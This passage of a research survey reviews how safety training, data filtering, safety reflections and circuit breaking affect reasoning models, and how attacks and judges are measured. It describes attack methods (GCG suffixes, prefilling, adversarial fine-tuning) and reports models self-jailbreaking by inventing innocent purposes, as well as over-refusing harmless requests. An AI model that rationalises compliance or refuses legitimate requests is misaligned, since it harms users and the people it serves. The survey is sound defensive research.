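|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | | 38.3 | |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered a lot of reasoning ability, but the models still lost 9 to 16 points. It also made them somewhat less safe on disguised requests. With DirectRefusal, rewriting lowered the share of safe responses on WildJailbreak from 98.8% to 91.2%. The 32B version showed the same pattern. Its reasoning average was 68.4% before safety training, 47.0% after the original DirectRefusal and 60.1% after the rewritten one, but rewriting lowered its share of safe responses on WildJailbreak from 91.6% to 82.0%.

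The gain may have come from more varied or longer traces rather than from the student's own style. It was 30 points for DirectRefusal, where every trace is the same short sentence, and only 3 for STAR-1, whose traces were already varied. Asking a model to rephrase one sentence a thousand times makes the traces more varied and presumably longer. Having an unrelated model paraphrase the same traces at the same length would separate the effect of style from the effects of variety and length.

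Xie and colleagues support their explanation by comparing each trained model's answers to MATH-500 problems with the untreated model's answers. As they added more original examples, the answers became less similar and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they held the total at 600 examples and replaced originals with rewrites, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. (Both experiments seem to include a model trained on 600 original examples, yet it scores 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other, so they may use different tests or the scores may be very noisy.)

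But similarity between outputs measures how training changed the model, not how well the training data matched the model. A model that answers a mathematics problem with a refusal will score badly on both similarity and accuracy. Xie and colleagues attribute the low word overlap to models repeating the safety phrases from their training data. That supports the simpler explanation, that the student learns to stop reasoning early, at least as well.

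The strength of the training matters too. s1.1-7B lost 17 points after training on STAR-1, whereas a 7B model in the original STAR-1 experiments lost 3. Xie and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high as in those experiments. They also tried QLoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, at a much lower rate. On rewritten DirectRefusal data, this gave 98.7% safety and a reasoning average of 59.2%, slightly above the untreated model's. This is the best result in the paper, but the comparison is strange because the same training on the original data left all three safety scores exactly unchanged, as if the training had had no effect.

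RealSafe-R1, a dataset from 2025, was an earlier attempt to solve the problem through better data. An existing reasoning model wrote its safety traces, which were then filtered for quality. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) found that a model trained on this data responded safely to 97% of harmful requests but refused about 65% of harmless ones, compared with 35% for STAR-1 and 5% for the untreated model. Filtering traces for quality evidently doesn't prevent over-refusal.

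Shorter traces may help. Xie and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which shorter traces gave a better balance between safety and reasoning. This makes sense if unfamiliar text causes the damage, because a short trace contains less of it. DirectRefusal suggests a limit to how far shortening helps, since its traces are about as short as possible and contain no reasoning.

### How little safety data restores refusals

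A student may also need far fewer safety traces than most datasets provide. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied chat models further trained on harmless reasoning tasks such as mathematics and code. Attack success rates rose from below 5% before this training to between 60% and 95% after it.

In 20% to 60% of the successful cases, the trace included an innocent purpose that the user had never mentioned, and the model then complied. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. The models could still recognize harmful requests, and labelled 95% to 99% of the same requests unsafe when the researchers asked. Self-jailbreaking could also explain why Jiang and colleagues' R1 models became much safer when they skipped the trace, because without one they can't write out a justification before answering.

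To repair the damage, Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from its original chat model on 1,000 science and mathematics examples, with some STAR-1 examples mixed in. Fifty STAR-1 examples were enough to bring refusals of harmful requests above 95%, with no visible loss on GPQA or MATH-500. About 37% of the safe outputs still contained self-jailbreaking in the trace, so the model still produced excuses for complying but acted on them less often.

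Reasoning training doesn't always weaken safety this way. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for models that became less safe while keeping their reasoning scores. Of the settings they tested, only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B did this. Two 14B runs, two models from other families and a different mathematics dataset did not show the pattern, in some cases because reasoning got worse as well. Even in the two Qwen models that did, the share of harmful responses only about doubled, from 10.0% to 20.3% and from 13.3% to 25.3%.

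Xie and colleagues trained on only ten examples, compared with Yong and Bach's fifty. Ten examples from STAR-1 gave the same average safety as the full thousand, about 98%. But the resulting model avoided over-refusing on only 30% of the harmless XSTest questions, compared with 49% after training on the full set and 100% before any safety training. Ten examples from R1-ACT, all harmful requests, gave 44%, while the full set, which also contains harmless requests, gave 81%. So a few examples can teach a model to refuse, but teaching it when to refuse takes more data. Yong and Bach's main results don't cover over-refusal, so it's hard to say whether their fifty examples avoid this problem.

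### Listing the harms before answering

*InvThink*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), changes the content of the safety reasoning by having the model list possible harms, analyse their consequences and set constraints for its answer before responding. If somebody asks how bank-code scams work, the model might note that scammers could use a detailed answer as a script and that victims would lose money. It might then decide to describe the warning signs but leave out the caller's lines. This lets the model consider what a safe answer would look like before it decides whether to answer or refuse.

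Kim and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, write this reasoning for about 30,000 training examples, with an average of 2.4 harms each. They fine-tuned open models on these examples, then used reinforcement learning with a reward based on how safe the final response was. A refusal can earn the full reward, so they also tried a version that deducts 0.3 for refusing a harmless request.

The table shows the average harmfulness of Qwen3-8B's responses to TRIDENT, a set of requests that would breach professional ethics in medicine, law or finance. The scale runs from 1 to 5, and lower is safer.

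| Treatment of Qwen3-8B | Ordinary version | With harms listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 3.12 | 2.02 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.95 | 1.58 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.62 | 1.22 |

Among the trained models, listing harms lowered the score by about 0.4. Gemini may account for some of that drop, because it wrote the added reasoning and was also one of the three judges. Kim and colleagues also compared fine-tuning on ordinary forward reasoning with fine-tuning on this inverse kind. They concluded that the balance between safety and helpfulness depended on the reinforcement learning stage, not on the direction of the reasoning.

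Training didn't cause the drop in reasoning scores that a safety tax would involve. The fully trained models gained up to 5 points on GPQA and MATH500. Kim and colleagues suggest that looking for ways to fail teaches a model to check constraints, which is also useful in mathematics. The gains come from one run each, and Kim and colleagues call the differences suggestive. Still, if traces from an outside model always damaged reasoning, we would expect lower scores here. Either the mismatch with Gemini's writing was harmless or reinforcement learning, which trains on the student's own outputs, repaired the damage.

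### Trick questions as safety training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, tried to improve safety with data that mostly isn't about safety. (This Wang is unconnected with STAR-1 or the Reddit experiments.) Their "cunning data" consists of 72,000 examples based on posts from Ruozhiba, a Chinese online forum known for absurd questions. One of their illustrations is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. A model that notices only the short distance will say to walk, but the car has to be there to be washed. Wang and colleagues hoped that a model trained to notice such traps would also notice a harmful aim behind an innocent-looking request.

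Their training method avoids most of the distribution mismatch because the student trains on its own answers instead of copying another model's prose. The student first answers a question. A frozen copy of the same model, which is also given a note explaining the trap, then computes its probabilities for each token of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's. The method has no separate objective for refusing.

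Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, where the improvement was largest, followed by the average score on five tests of mathematics, science and programming. The attack rates look high partly because they include "controversial" responses as well as unsafe ones.

| Model | Untreated | Cunning data only | Safety data only | Cunning, then safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
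| R1-7B | 83% / 72.9% | 72% / 71.3% | 83% / 71.8% | 73% / 72.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82% / 80.3% | 64% / 78.8% | 74% / 78.7% | 53% / 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77% / 78.4% | 47% / 78.5% | 65% / 77.5% | 41% / 77.9% |

Training on cunning data alone lowered the attack success rate by an average of 9 points across the three safety tests and slightly reduced over-refusal. Training on cunning data before ordinary safety training lowered the rate by 12 points more than safety training alone, though over-refusal rose by up to 2 points. Average reasoning scores changed little, but after training on cunning data alone, R1-7B lost 5 points on HumanEval and Qwen3-4B lost 7.

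The main confound is that 681 of the 72,000 examples are about safety-related subjects. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they never retrained the model without them, and that the count doesn't include all the sensitive material. These examples could matter even at under 1% of the data, since Yong and Bach needed only fifty safety examples to restore refusals, though they may have less effect because they don't demonstrate refusals. The experiment therefore can't establish that unrelated puzzles made the models safer. It also doesn't separate the effect of the questions from that of the training method, and each result comes from a single run.

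The traces suggest a slightly different explanation from the one Wang and colleagues set out to test. After safety training, the models that had seen cunning data were no better at working out the real aim of a disguised request. But they were 14 to 16 points more likely to decide how to respond by applying a safety rule before they began any harmful planning. This looks more like a remedy for self-jailbreaking, where a model recognises the harm and goes ahead anyway, than an improvement in detecting disguised requests.

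### Correcting the update instead of the text

A developer can also leave the training text alone and restrict how it changes the weights. Sun and colleagues do this in *SAVeR²* with gradient projection, although their full method also uses new data and rewards. At each step they calculate a safety gradient $g_s$ and a reasoning gradient $g_r$. If the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, a step that improves safety makes reasoning worse. Sun and colleagues then remove the conflicting part:

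$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r.$$

Suppose a model has two weights, with $g_r = (2, 0)$ and $g_s = (-1, 2)$. The inner product is $-2$, so the gradients conflict. The formula adds half of $g_r$ to $g_s$, which gives $\tilde{g}_s = (0, 2)$. The corrected safety step doesn't change the first weight, and it changes the second as much as the original step would have.

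The guarantee is that the corrected safety step doesn't reduce the reasoning reward to first order, meaning as long as the step is small enough to treat the reward as a straight line. Real steps are larger, so some loss can build up through curvature. Sun and colleagues bound the total loss over $T$ steps by

$$\tfrac{1}{2} L \sum_{t} \big(\eta_t \|d_t\|\big)^2,$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, $d_t$ is the corrected safety gradient plus a weighted reasoning gradient, and $L$ limits how sharply the reward can curve. Nobody knows $L$ for a large model, so the bound doesn't say how many points a model might lose on a test.

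The guarantee also protects only the reasoning skills that $g_r$ represents. Sun and colleagues calculate $g_r$ from a sample of mathematics, programming and general problems, choosing those that conflict least with safety. This preserves more of the safety gradient, but it leaves out the problems on which safety training is most likely to harm performance. The guarantee also does not cover anything the model loses in the fine-tuning before this stage.

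In practice the full method did well. For R1-7B, average safety rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while average general ability went from 65.5% to 64.8%. Its LiveCodeBench score fell by 6 points, though that is only about ten problems. The ablation suggests that projection played a modest part:

| Version of R1-7B | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 92.8 | 39.8 |
| Without reasoning data | 90.6 | 30.1 |
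| With reasoning data, without projection | 90.6 | 32.5 |
| Full method | 93.1 | 33.7 |

Projection added 2.5 points on MATH-500 and 1.2 on LiveCodeBench, which are small enough to be partly noise.

Zhu and colleagues' Safety-Direction Penalty protects safety through the loss alone, without adding safety examples to the training set. They find the direction in the model's internal states that separates refusing from complying, then add a penalty to the loss whenever the states move along that direction during ordinary reasoning training. This cut Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful responses from 25.3% to 11.3%, below its level before reasoning training. Its GPQA score fell from 35.7% to 31.3%, so protecting safety through the loss may also reduce capability. They didn't compare the penalty with mixing in fifty safety examples, which would be easier for most developers.

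Changing the data looks like the better place to start. Rewriting the examples recovered 20 to 30 points of reasoning on two datasets, while projection recovered 1 to 3. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of rewriting, because Xie and colleagues began with models that harsh training had badly damaged, while Sun and colleagues had far less to recover. The QLoRA result suggests that a gentler update might have prevented much of that damage without any rewriting.

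The division between data and optimizer is also imprecise. DGR, cunning data and SAVeR² all train the student largely on text it wrote itself, and the last two do so as part of the training algorithm. Training on self-written text seems a more promising explanation than projection for their small losses in skill, though none of these experiments isolates its effect.

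## When to intervene in training, and what to combine

The methods in the last section all act after pretraining. A developer who trains a model from scratch can intervene earlier, but must decide when to introduce the treated data and which treatments to combine. Both decisions depend heavily on whether the developer will keep control of the finished model.

### Four starting points

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* tests timing with the data from *Safety Pretraining*. The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens each. They switched the training data from safe web text to a mixture that also contained the rewrites, refusal dialogues and moral lessons. The switch happened at the very start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Never switching amounts to filtering out all the unsafe text. The researchers compare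 the delayed starts to the way people usually learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars.

The researchers trained versions with and without the warning token for unsafe text, and tested them with ordinary sampling and with SafeBeam, which uses that token to discard risky candidates. One of the attacks, GCG, searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model likely to begin its answer with "Sure". The table shows the safest starting point in each test.

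| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning on GSM8K | About 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The paper generally recommends intervening early. Most of the SafeBeam results support this, but with ordinary sampling a delayed start did better. Before instruction tuning, the model that never switched was the least safe under ordinary sampling, which agrees with what Maini and colleagues found when they trained only on the cleanest data.

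An earlier start also means more training on the treated mixture: 600 billion tokens at 0%, 480 billion at 20% and 240 billion at 60%. According to the first version of the paper, the experiments don't control for this. If the amount were all that mattered, the 0% start would be safest in every case, but with ordinary sampling it isn't. This suggests that either a clean beginning helps or too much synthetic text does harm. With SafeBeam, the 0% start may have been safest only because the model saw the warning token more often.

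The difference between 20% and 60% could also be due to chance. The error bands seem to come from sampling the same models several times, which leaves out the variation between pretraining runs. Each run took about a week on 32 processors, so repeating the runs would have taken a lot of compute.

Over-refusal changed little. On Alpaca, a set of ordinary harmless requests, starting earlier slightly reduced refusals with ordinary sampling and slightly increased them with SafeBeam, though the answers SafeBeam did produce were more helpful. Few Alpaca requests look dangerous, so the results are weak evidence about how the models handle harmless questions with alarming wording. The researchers measured general ability with mostly the same tests as Maini and colleagues. Some of these tests are too hard for models of this size, so they would not reveal a modest loss of reasoning.

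Starting the intervention about 20% of the way through training looks like the best choice for an open-weight model, because its users will probably use ordinary sampling. A company that hosts its model and runs SafeBeam has a reason to intervene from the beginning, unless it is mainly worried about attacks like GCG.

Filtering out dangerous knowledge is different, since any delay gives the model time to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues filtered throughout training and varied only how carefully they did it at each stage. Adding the ModernBERT check to the annealing data raised the MMLU score by 1.6 points when the pretraining data was filtered with the blocklist alone, and by 0.8 points when it also had the ModernBERT check. These differences are small but make sense, because the annealing data contained many scientific papers. The check also took about a ninth as much compute on the annealing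 data as on the pretraining data.

### Deriving harmful answers from harmless text

*Beyond Safe Data* argues that a model can learn unsafe behaviour even if every document in its training data is safe. To show this, the researchers built an artificial world, *MedSafetyWorld*, in which compounds cause good or bad health outcomes. The sentence "drug B leads to heart failure" counts as safe because a patient may need to know about side effects, but naming drug B to a user who wants to cause heart failure counts as harmful.

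Researchers trained small models (135 million weights) on different versions of the text, then taught all of them to refuse harmful requests. They attacked the models by prefilling, which means writing the first word of the model's answer, and by fine-tuning the models on harmless data.

| Treatment of the training text | ASR with prefilling | ASR after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Delete text that names a cause for a bad outcome | 30.6% | 43.2% |
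| Rewrite that text with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Delete all text about bad outcomes | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Delete text that names a cause, and add safety reflections | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The training data for the models in the top row had no sentences that went from a bad outcome to its cause. But it did include the fact that drug B leads to heart failure, and the models learned from harmless examples to answer questions about an outcome with the name of a compound. They could combine the two to name drug B when asked what causes heart failure.

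This shows that deleting harmful phrasing is not enough. The "safe" text still contained every dangerous fact in the opposite direction, so the result doesn't show that models create dangerous knowledge from nothing. Deleting the facts themselves worked, as it did in *Deep Ignorance*, but here it also cut accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Part of that loss may be unavoidable, because questions about side effects count as safe in this world, and a model that has read nothing about bad outcomes can't answer them.

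The argument seems strongest for harms like telephone fraud. A bank's warning tells customers what a fraudster will say, so a model only has to reverse the warning to get a plan. Working out from ordinary virology how to make a weapon would take many more steps, and a world with one-step relations can't show whether a model could complete them.

### Putting verdicts into the text

The researchers' remedy, Safety Reflection Pretraining, teaches the model to keep judging the text it has just read or written. They prepare the data as follows:

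1. Split each document at sentence ends into segments of up to about 100 words.
2. Have a small safety classifier judge each segment.
3. Insert the verdict after the segment, between two markers. It is either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence.
4. After an "Unsafe" verdict, add the token that ends a text, so that the model learns to stop there.
5. Put the same verdicts into the fine-tuning responses, starting with a verdict on the user's request.

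In the telephone-fraud post, the explanation of bank codes might be labeled "Safe" and the caller's lines "Unsafe". Unlike Maini and colleagues' randomly placed warning token, a reflection always labels the segment just before it, so the model can stop itself without a special decoding method.

The main experiment used models with 1.7 billion weights, pretrained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The researchers compared a model trained with reflections to one trained without them and to SafeLM, which Maini and colleagues released. All three refused nearly every direct harmful request. After adversarial fine-tuning, the model with reflections complied with 7% of harmful requests, while the other two complied with over 75%. SafeBeam lowered SafeLM's compliance rate, but the rate stayed above 60%.

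The 7% rate depends on two precautions that only a host can enforce. The researchers mixed about 30 of the model's original fine-tuning examples into the attacker's data and began every response with the marker that opens a reflection. Without these precautions, the rate rose from 7% to 79.5% after adversarial fine-tuning and from zero to 20.75% after benign fine-tuning. Reflections therefore offer an open-weight model little protection against fine-tuning.

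It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from reflecting and how much from training on more safety labels. A model trained on reflections only during fine-tuning was less robust, so including them in pretraining does help. But pretraining with reflections also exposed the model to millions of extra verdicts from a safety classifier. The main experiments don't include a model trained on the same verdicts in another form, such as a list at the end of each document. SafeLM is the closest to such a control, but it differs in training text, amount of training and fine-tuning.

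With the extra verdicts, the model caught 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for the model trained on reflections only during fine-tuning. But precision fell from 97.8% to 94.9%, so for every 1,000 unsafe responses, false alarms would rise from about 18 to 49. Since an "Unsafe" verdict ends the response, false alarms could cause over-refusals.

Adding reflections to a whole corpus is expensive. The researchers suggest that larger models might need them only in a later part of the corpus, but nobody has tested this. The timing study gives some reason to doubt it, because SafeBeam usually worked best when training included the warning token from the start.

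### What circuit breaking adds to a filter

Treatments complement each other when they fail in different situations. Filtering can't stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in its prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues combined it with circuit breaking. Circuit breaking trains small added sets of weights so that the model's internal states on dangerous text point in a direction unrelated to the original, while its internal states on harmless text stay the same.

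| Situation | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt contains 16 example questions and answers | Partly resists | Resists better |
| Prompt contains a passage with the answer | Fails | Resists |
| Benign fine-tuning | Resists | Soon fails |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, up to 10,000 steps | Resists best | Fails much sooner |

The combined model resisted the example questions better than the filtered model did. It also resisted attacks that tamper directly with its internal states, and made little use of passages in the prompt.

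An attack that combined fine-tuning with a passage in the prompt still succeeded against every model. This is expected because fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking and the passage supplies the knowledge that the filter removed. Combining filtering with circuit breaking mainly helps against people who use only one of these attacks, which includes most ordinary users but probably not a determined attacker with access to the weights.

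### What developers say they do

Companies publish much less detail about their filters than these papers contain. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. None of them explained precisely what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how they checked that removing it had worked. Anthropic's 33% result comes from a separate research experiment, so it doesn't show what filtering did to a released Claude model.

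The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives somewhat more detail. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion weights from a company called Reflection (unrelated to safety reflections). The company removed the sexual content and personal data mentioned earlier, and also removed duplicates to reduce memorisation, but the section on these filters gives no measure of their effect.

The report says that Beam answered 61% of the questions correctly on a test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, the highest score among 13 open models. The test's makers say that 31% is better than the median expert. Reflection still rates the biological risk as "Limited", because it compares Beam with other open models that score about as well. Reflection had left filters for specific harms to future work, so the high score doesn't mean that a filter failed.

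Most of the measured safety effects come from post-training. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. Reinforcement learning on the model's safety-trained precursor raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and lowered compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Reflection then merged this model with one trained for general capability, which lowered refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. If each change is relative to the stage before, the net effect was about 3.5% more refusals of harmful requests and 1.6% less compliance with harmless ones. The reinforcement learning used five harmful requests for every harmless one, which may be why the model became so cautious.

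### Two worked plans

Nobody has tested either of the following plans as a whole. They combine results from different models, so a developer would need to check that the parts don't interfere with each other.

Suppose a developer wants to release an open-weight model and worries that it could help somebody make a biological weapon.

1. **Filter from the first token.** She decides which knowledge the model should lack, and removes documents that contain it from all the training data. A cheap filter can handle most web text, but the annealing data deserves a more careful classifier.
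2. **Replace the deleted papers with safe ones from nearby fields.** She should not rewrite or fuzzify them, because the false papers in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that biology vocabulary alone can help a model on some questions.
3. **Treat other harmful text separately.** Rewrites and refusals for subjects such as fraud and threats can enter after about 20% of training. The biology filter has to run before the rewriter does, or dangerous papers may come back in simpler language.
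4. **Add refusal training and circuit breaking at the end.** These help against people who only write prompts, but she should assume that anyone who fine-tunes the model can remove them.
5. **Try the combined attack before release.** She fine-tunes a copy on relevant papers and gives it others in the prompt. It will probably answer many of the questions, so she should compare it with public models that have the same papers. If her model helps an attacker more than they do, she has a reason not to release it.

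A developer who starts from someone else's pretrained model can't carry out the first three steps as described, and can use only the remaining safeguards, which are the easiest to remove.

A hosted reasoning model with a harassment problem needs a different plan. Suppose users ask it for messages that will frighten a former partner. Writing a threat takes little rare knowledge, so filtering out the whole subject would mostly make the model worse at helping victims and moderators. The developer should remove home addresses and other private details from the pretraining data but keep discussions of harassment. Rewriting abusive threads or masking their loss can help the model learn to recognise abuse with less practice in writing it. The developer can also use safety reflections, having control over how the model runs.

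Most of the work comes during and after reasoning training. He could start by mixing about fifty safety examples into the mathematics and science data, since that many restored refusals in Yong and Bach's experiment. The traces should explain what is wrong with each request, preferably in the model's own wording. One-line refusals are the format most likely to damage the model's reasoning. He then needs a larger number of harmless requests that look similar to the harmful ones, such as a stalking victim asking how stalkers find addresses, or a novelist asking for a threatening letter. A reward for both safety and helpfulness can teach the model to offer an alternative, such as a firm message asking the former partner to return some belongings.

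If customers can fine-tune the model, the developer should mix some of the model's original fine-tuning examples into their data. The developer also needs to monitor use across conversations, because someone can harass a person with fifty messages that each look harmless, and changing the training data won't reveal that they all went to the same person.

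## Testing a treated model for safety and for lost ability

A developer who follows either of those plans still has to test the finished model. She could proceed in this order:

1. Before training, write down the lowest safety and ability scores she will accept.
2. Train two control models. One uses the untreated data, and the other uses data that has lost the same number of tokens at random. (For added fine-tuning data, the second control can train on the same number of harmless examples.)
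3. Send harmful requests to every model, and judge the traces and responses separately.
4. If the aim was to remove dangerous knowledge, test for it with and without a relevant passage in the prompt.
5. Send harmless requests that look harmful, to measure over-refusal.
6. Test the subjects closest to the one she removed.
7. Test reasoning on problems that need long traces.
8. Repeat the tests after benign fine-tuning and after adversarial fine-tuning.

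The random control shows how much of a change comes from training on less data, as it did in the tests of SAFT. The random deletions should come from sources similar to those the filter deletes. A biology filter deletes many scientific papers, so a fair control would delete papers on other subjects rather than random web pages.

### Harmful requests that are too easy

AdvBench, which Chen and colleagues used to test FuSaR, no longer separates many recent models. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) reports an average attack success rate of only 3.86% on it across ten models. Switching to StrongREJECT doesn't help, because the average on that benchmark was 3.54%.

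AdvBench is also repetitive. By Golchin and Wetter's measure, over 45% of its 520 requests are nearly identical to another one. At a looser similarity threshold, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% of the problems in an equally large sample of GSM8K. If the requests came in groups of four that a model always treated alike, the 520 would give no more information than 130 separate ones. The requests also use blunt phrases such as "without getting caught", so a model could do well just by refusing any request that contains one.

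Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, avoided the standard test sets because their models already scored close to the maximum on them. They used 2,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak and the 500 in FORTRESS, which experts wrote on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and financial crime. The table shows how STAR-1 training changed four reasoning models' responses to these requests and to a separate set of harmless ones.

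| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 41.0% | 6.0% | 45.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 39.2% | 21.2% | 49.8% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 35.8% | 38.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 71.7% | 44.9% | 14.8% |

In the FuSaR experiments, STAR-1 brought harmful responses on AdvBench below 5% for every model. In the tests by Ri and colleagues, the treated models still complied with 36% to 72% of the harmful requests. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, became far more compliant, perhaps because the new training disturbed its earlier safety training. These rates aren't directly comparable with FuSaR's, since Ri and colleagues count any compliance, even a general answer that gives no dangerous detail.

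The base model in *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) scored 58.4 out of 100 for safety on FORTRESS, so a treated model still has room to improve on it. The judge checks each answer against about seven yes-or-no criteria specific to the request, which are more definite than whether the answer is "harmful".

For a reasoning model, the developer should count how often each of the four combinations occurs: a harmless or harmful trace followed by a harmless or harmful response. Separate rates for traces and responses, like those reported for FuSaR, don't show how often a harmful trace leads to a harmful response.

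Testers should also be wary of reasoning traces that discuss safety at length. Ri and colleagues found that only 15% to 34% of traces swung between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, and that 71% to 92% of those swings had no significant effect on the response. Testers should still check traces for operational detail, because users may read them and other models may be trained on them.

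### What automatic judges get wrong

The simplest way to judge an output is to check it for phrases from a list of common refusals. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for testing fine-tuned models, calculates an attack success rate this way. An empty output could count as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase. An apology followed by full instructions could count as safe. The models that Kim and Kim trained to explain the danger without a refusal sentence would score badly on such a test.

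Language models are more flexible judges, but they make mistakes too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four of them with human labels on the outputs of attacked models, and finds that their accuracy was only slightly better than chance. The test was harder than usual because it included only outputs that an earlier judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals. Humans considered only 1,437 of these 6,642 outputs (22%) harmful, so the result mainly shows that judges are bad at catching each other's false alarms. Adding more judges does not reliably fix this, since the four sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

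False alarms matter most when harmful outputs are rare, as with document filters. If $p$ is the true share of harmful outputs, $r$ the judge's recall and $f$ its false-positive rate, the measured rate is

$$\text{ASR} = rp + f(1-p).$$

Suppose 2% of a model's outputs are harmful, and the judge has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The measured rate is 6.7%, and only about a quarter of the flagged outputs are harmful. Suppose a second model is equally safe but writes in a vague style that raises the judge's false-positive rate to 10%. Its measured rate is 11.6%, and the judge's additional false positives account for the entire difference of nearly 5 points.

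*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects the measured rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. That removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful outputs that the judge missed. Rearranging the formula corrects for both:

$$p = \frac{\text{ASR} - f}{r - f}.$$

To estimate $r$ and $f$, people have to label a random sample of flagged and unflagged outputs from each model, preferably without knowing which model wrote them. A judge's error rates may differ between models, because treatments change how models write.

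A judge may also fail to apply the developer's definition of harm. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the safety definition differed from their own. This is a problem for fuzzification and safe-completion training because the developer accepts a general account but not operational detail.

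Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* that judges were less reliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance than on overt harm such as violence. A judge that works well on threats may therefore do badly on telephone fraud.

### Dangerous knowledge and multiple-choice shortcuts

Multiple-choice tests can make a model seem to know more than it does. On WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest option scores 46%, far above chance. This strategy also beats both filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, so their scores on the full test don't prove that they learned any of the relevant biology.

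O'Brien and colleagues looked for such shortcuts by showing three other models the answer options without the question. Each got between 50% and 55% right. The researchers set aside the 405 questions that all three answered correctly, leaving a "robust" set of 868.

For the cloze (fill-in) version, they dropped 197 questions that make sense only if the model can see all the options, such as those with "all of the above". They then scored each possible answer $a$ by its average log-probability per token:

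$$s(a) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \log p(a_t \mid \text{question}, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}).$$

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Averaging prevents long answers from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. The table gives the percentages of correct answers.

| Filter | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions | 1,076 cloze questions |
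|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Strong | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 24.4 |
| Weak | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | 26.8 |

Removing the shortcut questions lowered the unfiltered model's score by 9.6 points and the strongly filtered model's by 5.2, so the gap between them shrank from 12.9 points to 8.5. But the gap on the shortcut questions was 24 points. If those questions tested only the ability to spot clues, filtering out biology should have made much less difference.

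One question left out of the robust set asks what a certain enzyme does when influenza viruses replicate. The correct option is the longest, but it also seems to be the only accurate statement about the enzyme, so a model that knows virology could choose it without seeing the question. The robust set therefore probably leaves out some questions that test real knowledge, along with those that models can answer through shortcuts.

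The test format can also change how models compare. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, beat the unfiltered model by 8 points on the full test, but the two were level on the cloze version. Developers should report both formats. They should also have experts grade some written answers, because a chance score on the cloze test shows only that the model doesn't favour the right answer over three wrong ones.

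### Over-refusal and nearby subjects

Ri and colleagues measured over-refusal with 2,885 harmless requests from the OR-Bench-Hard, FalseReject and CoCoNot datasets. Researchers designed many of these requests to provoke mistaken refusals, so they are a harder test than everyday requests but overstate how often a model would refuse an ordinary user. A sample of ordinary requests gives a better estimate of that rate.

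FORTRESS pairs every harmful request with a harmless one on a similar topic. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), which adapts the idea to South Korea, explains that a well-calibrated model should refuse the harmful request and answer the other. A model that refuses both is probably reacting to the topic. The harmless requests may be too easy, though, since Palmyra x6 scored 97.4 out of 100 on them without the instructions that its developer normally adds to each conversation. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports results only for the harmful requests, so its FORTRESS scores don't show whether a model also refuses harmless ones.

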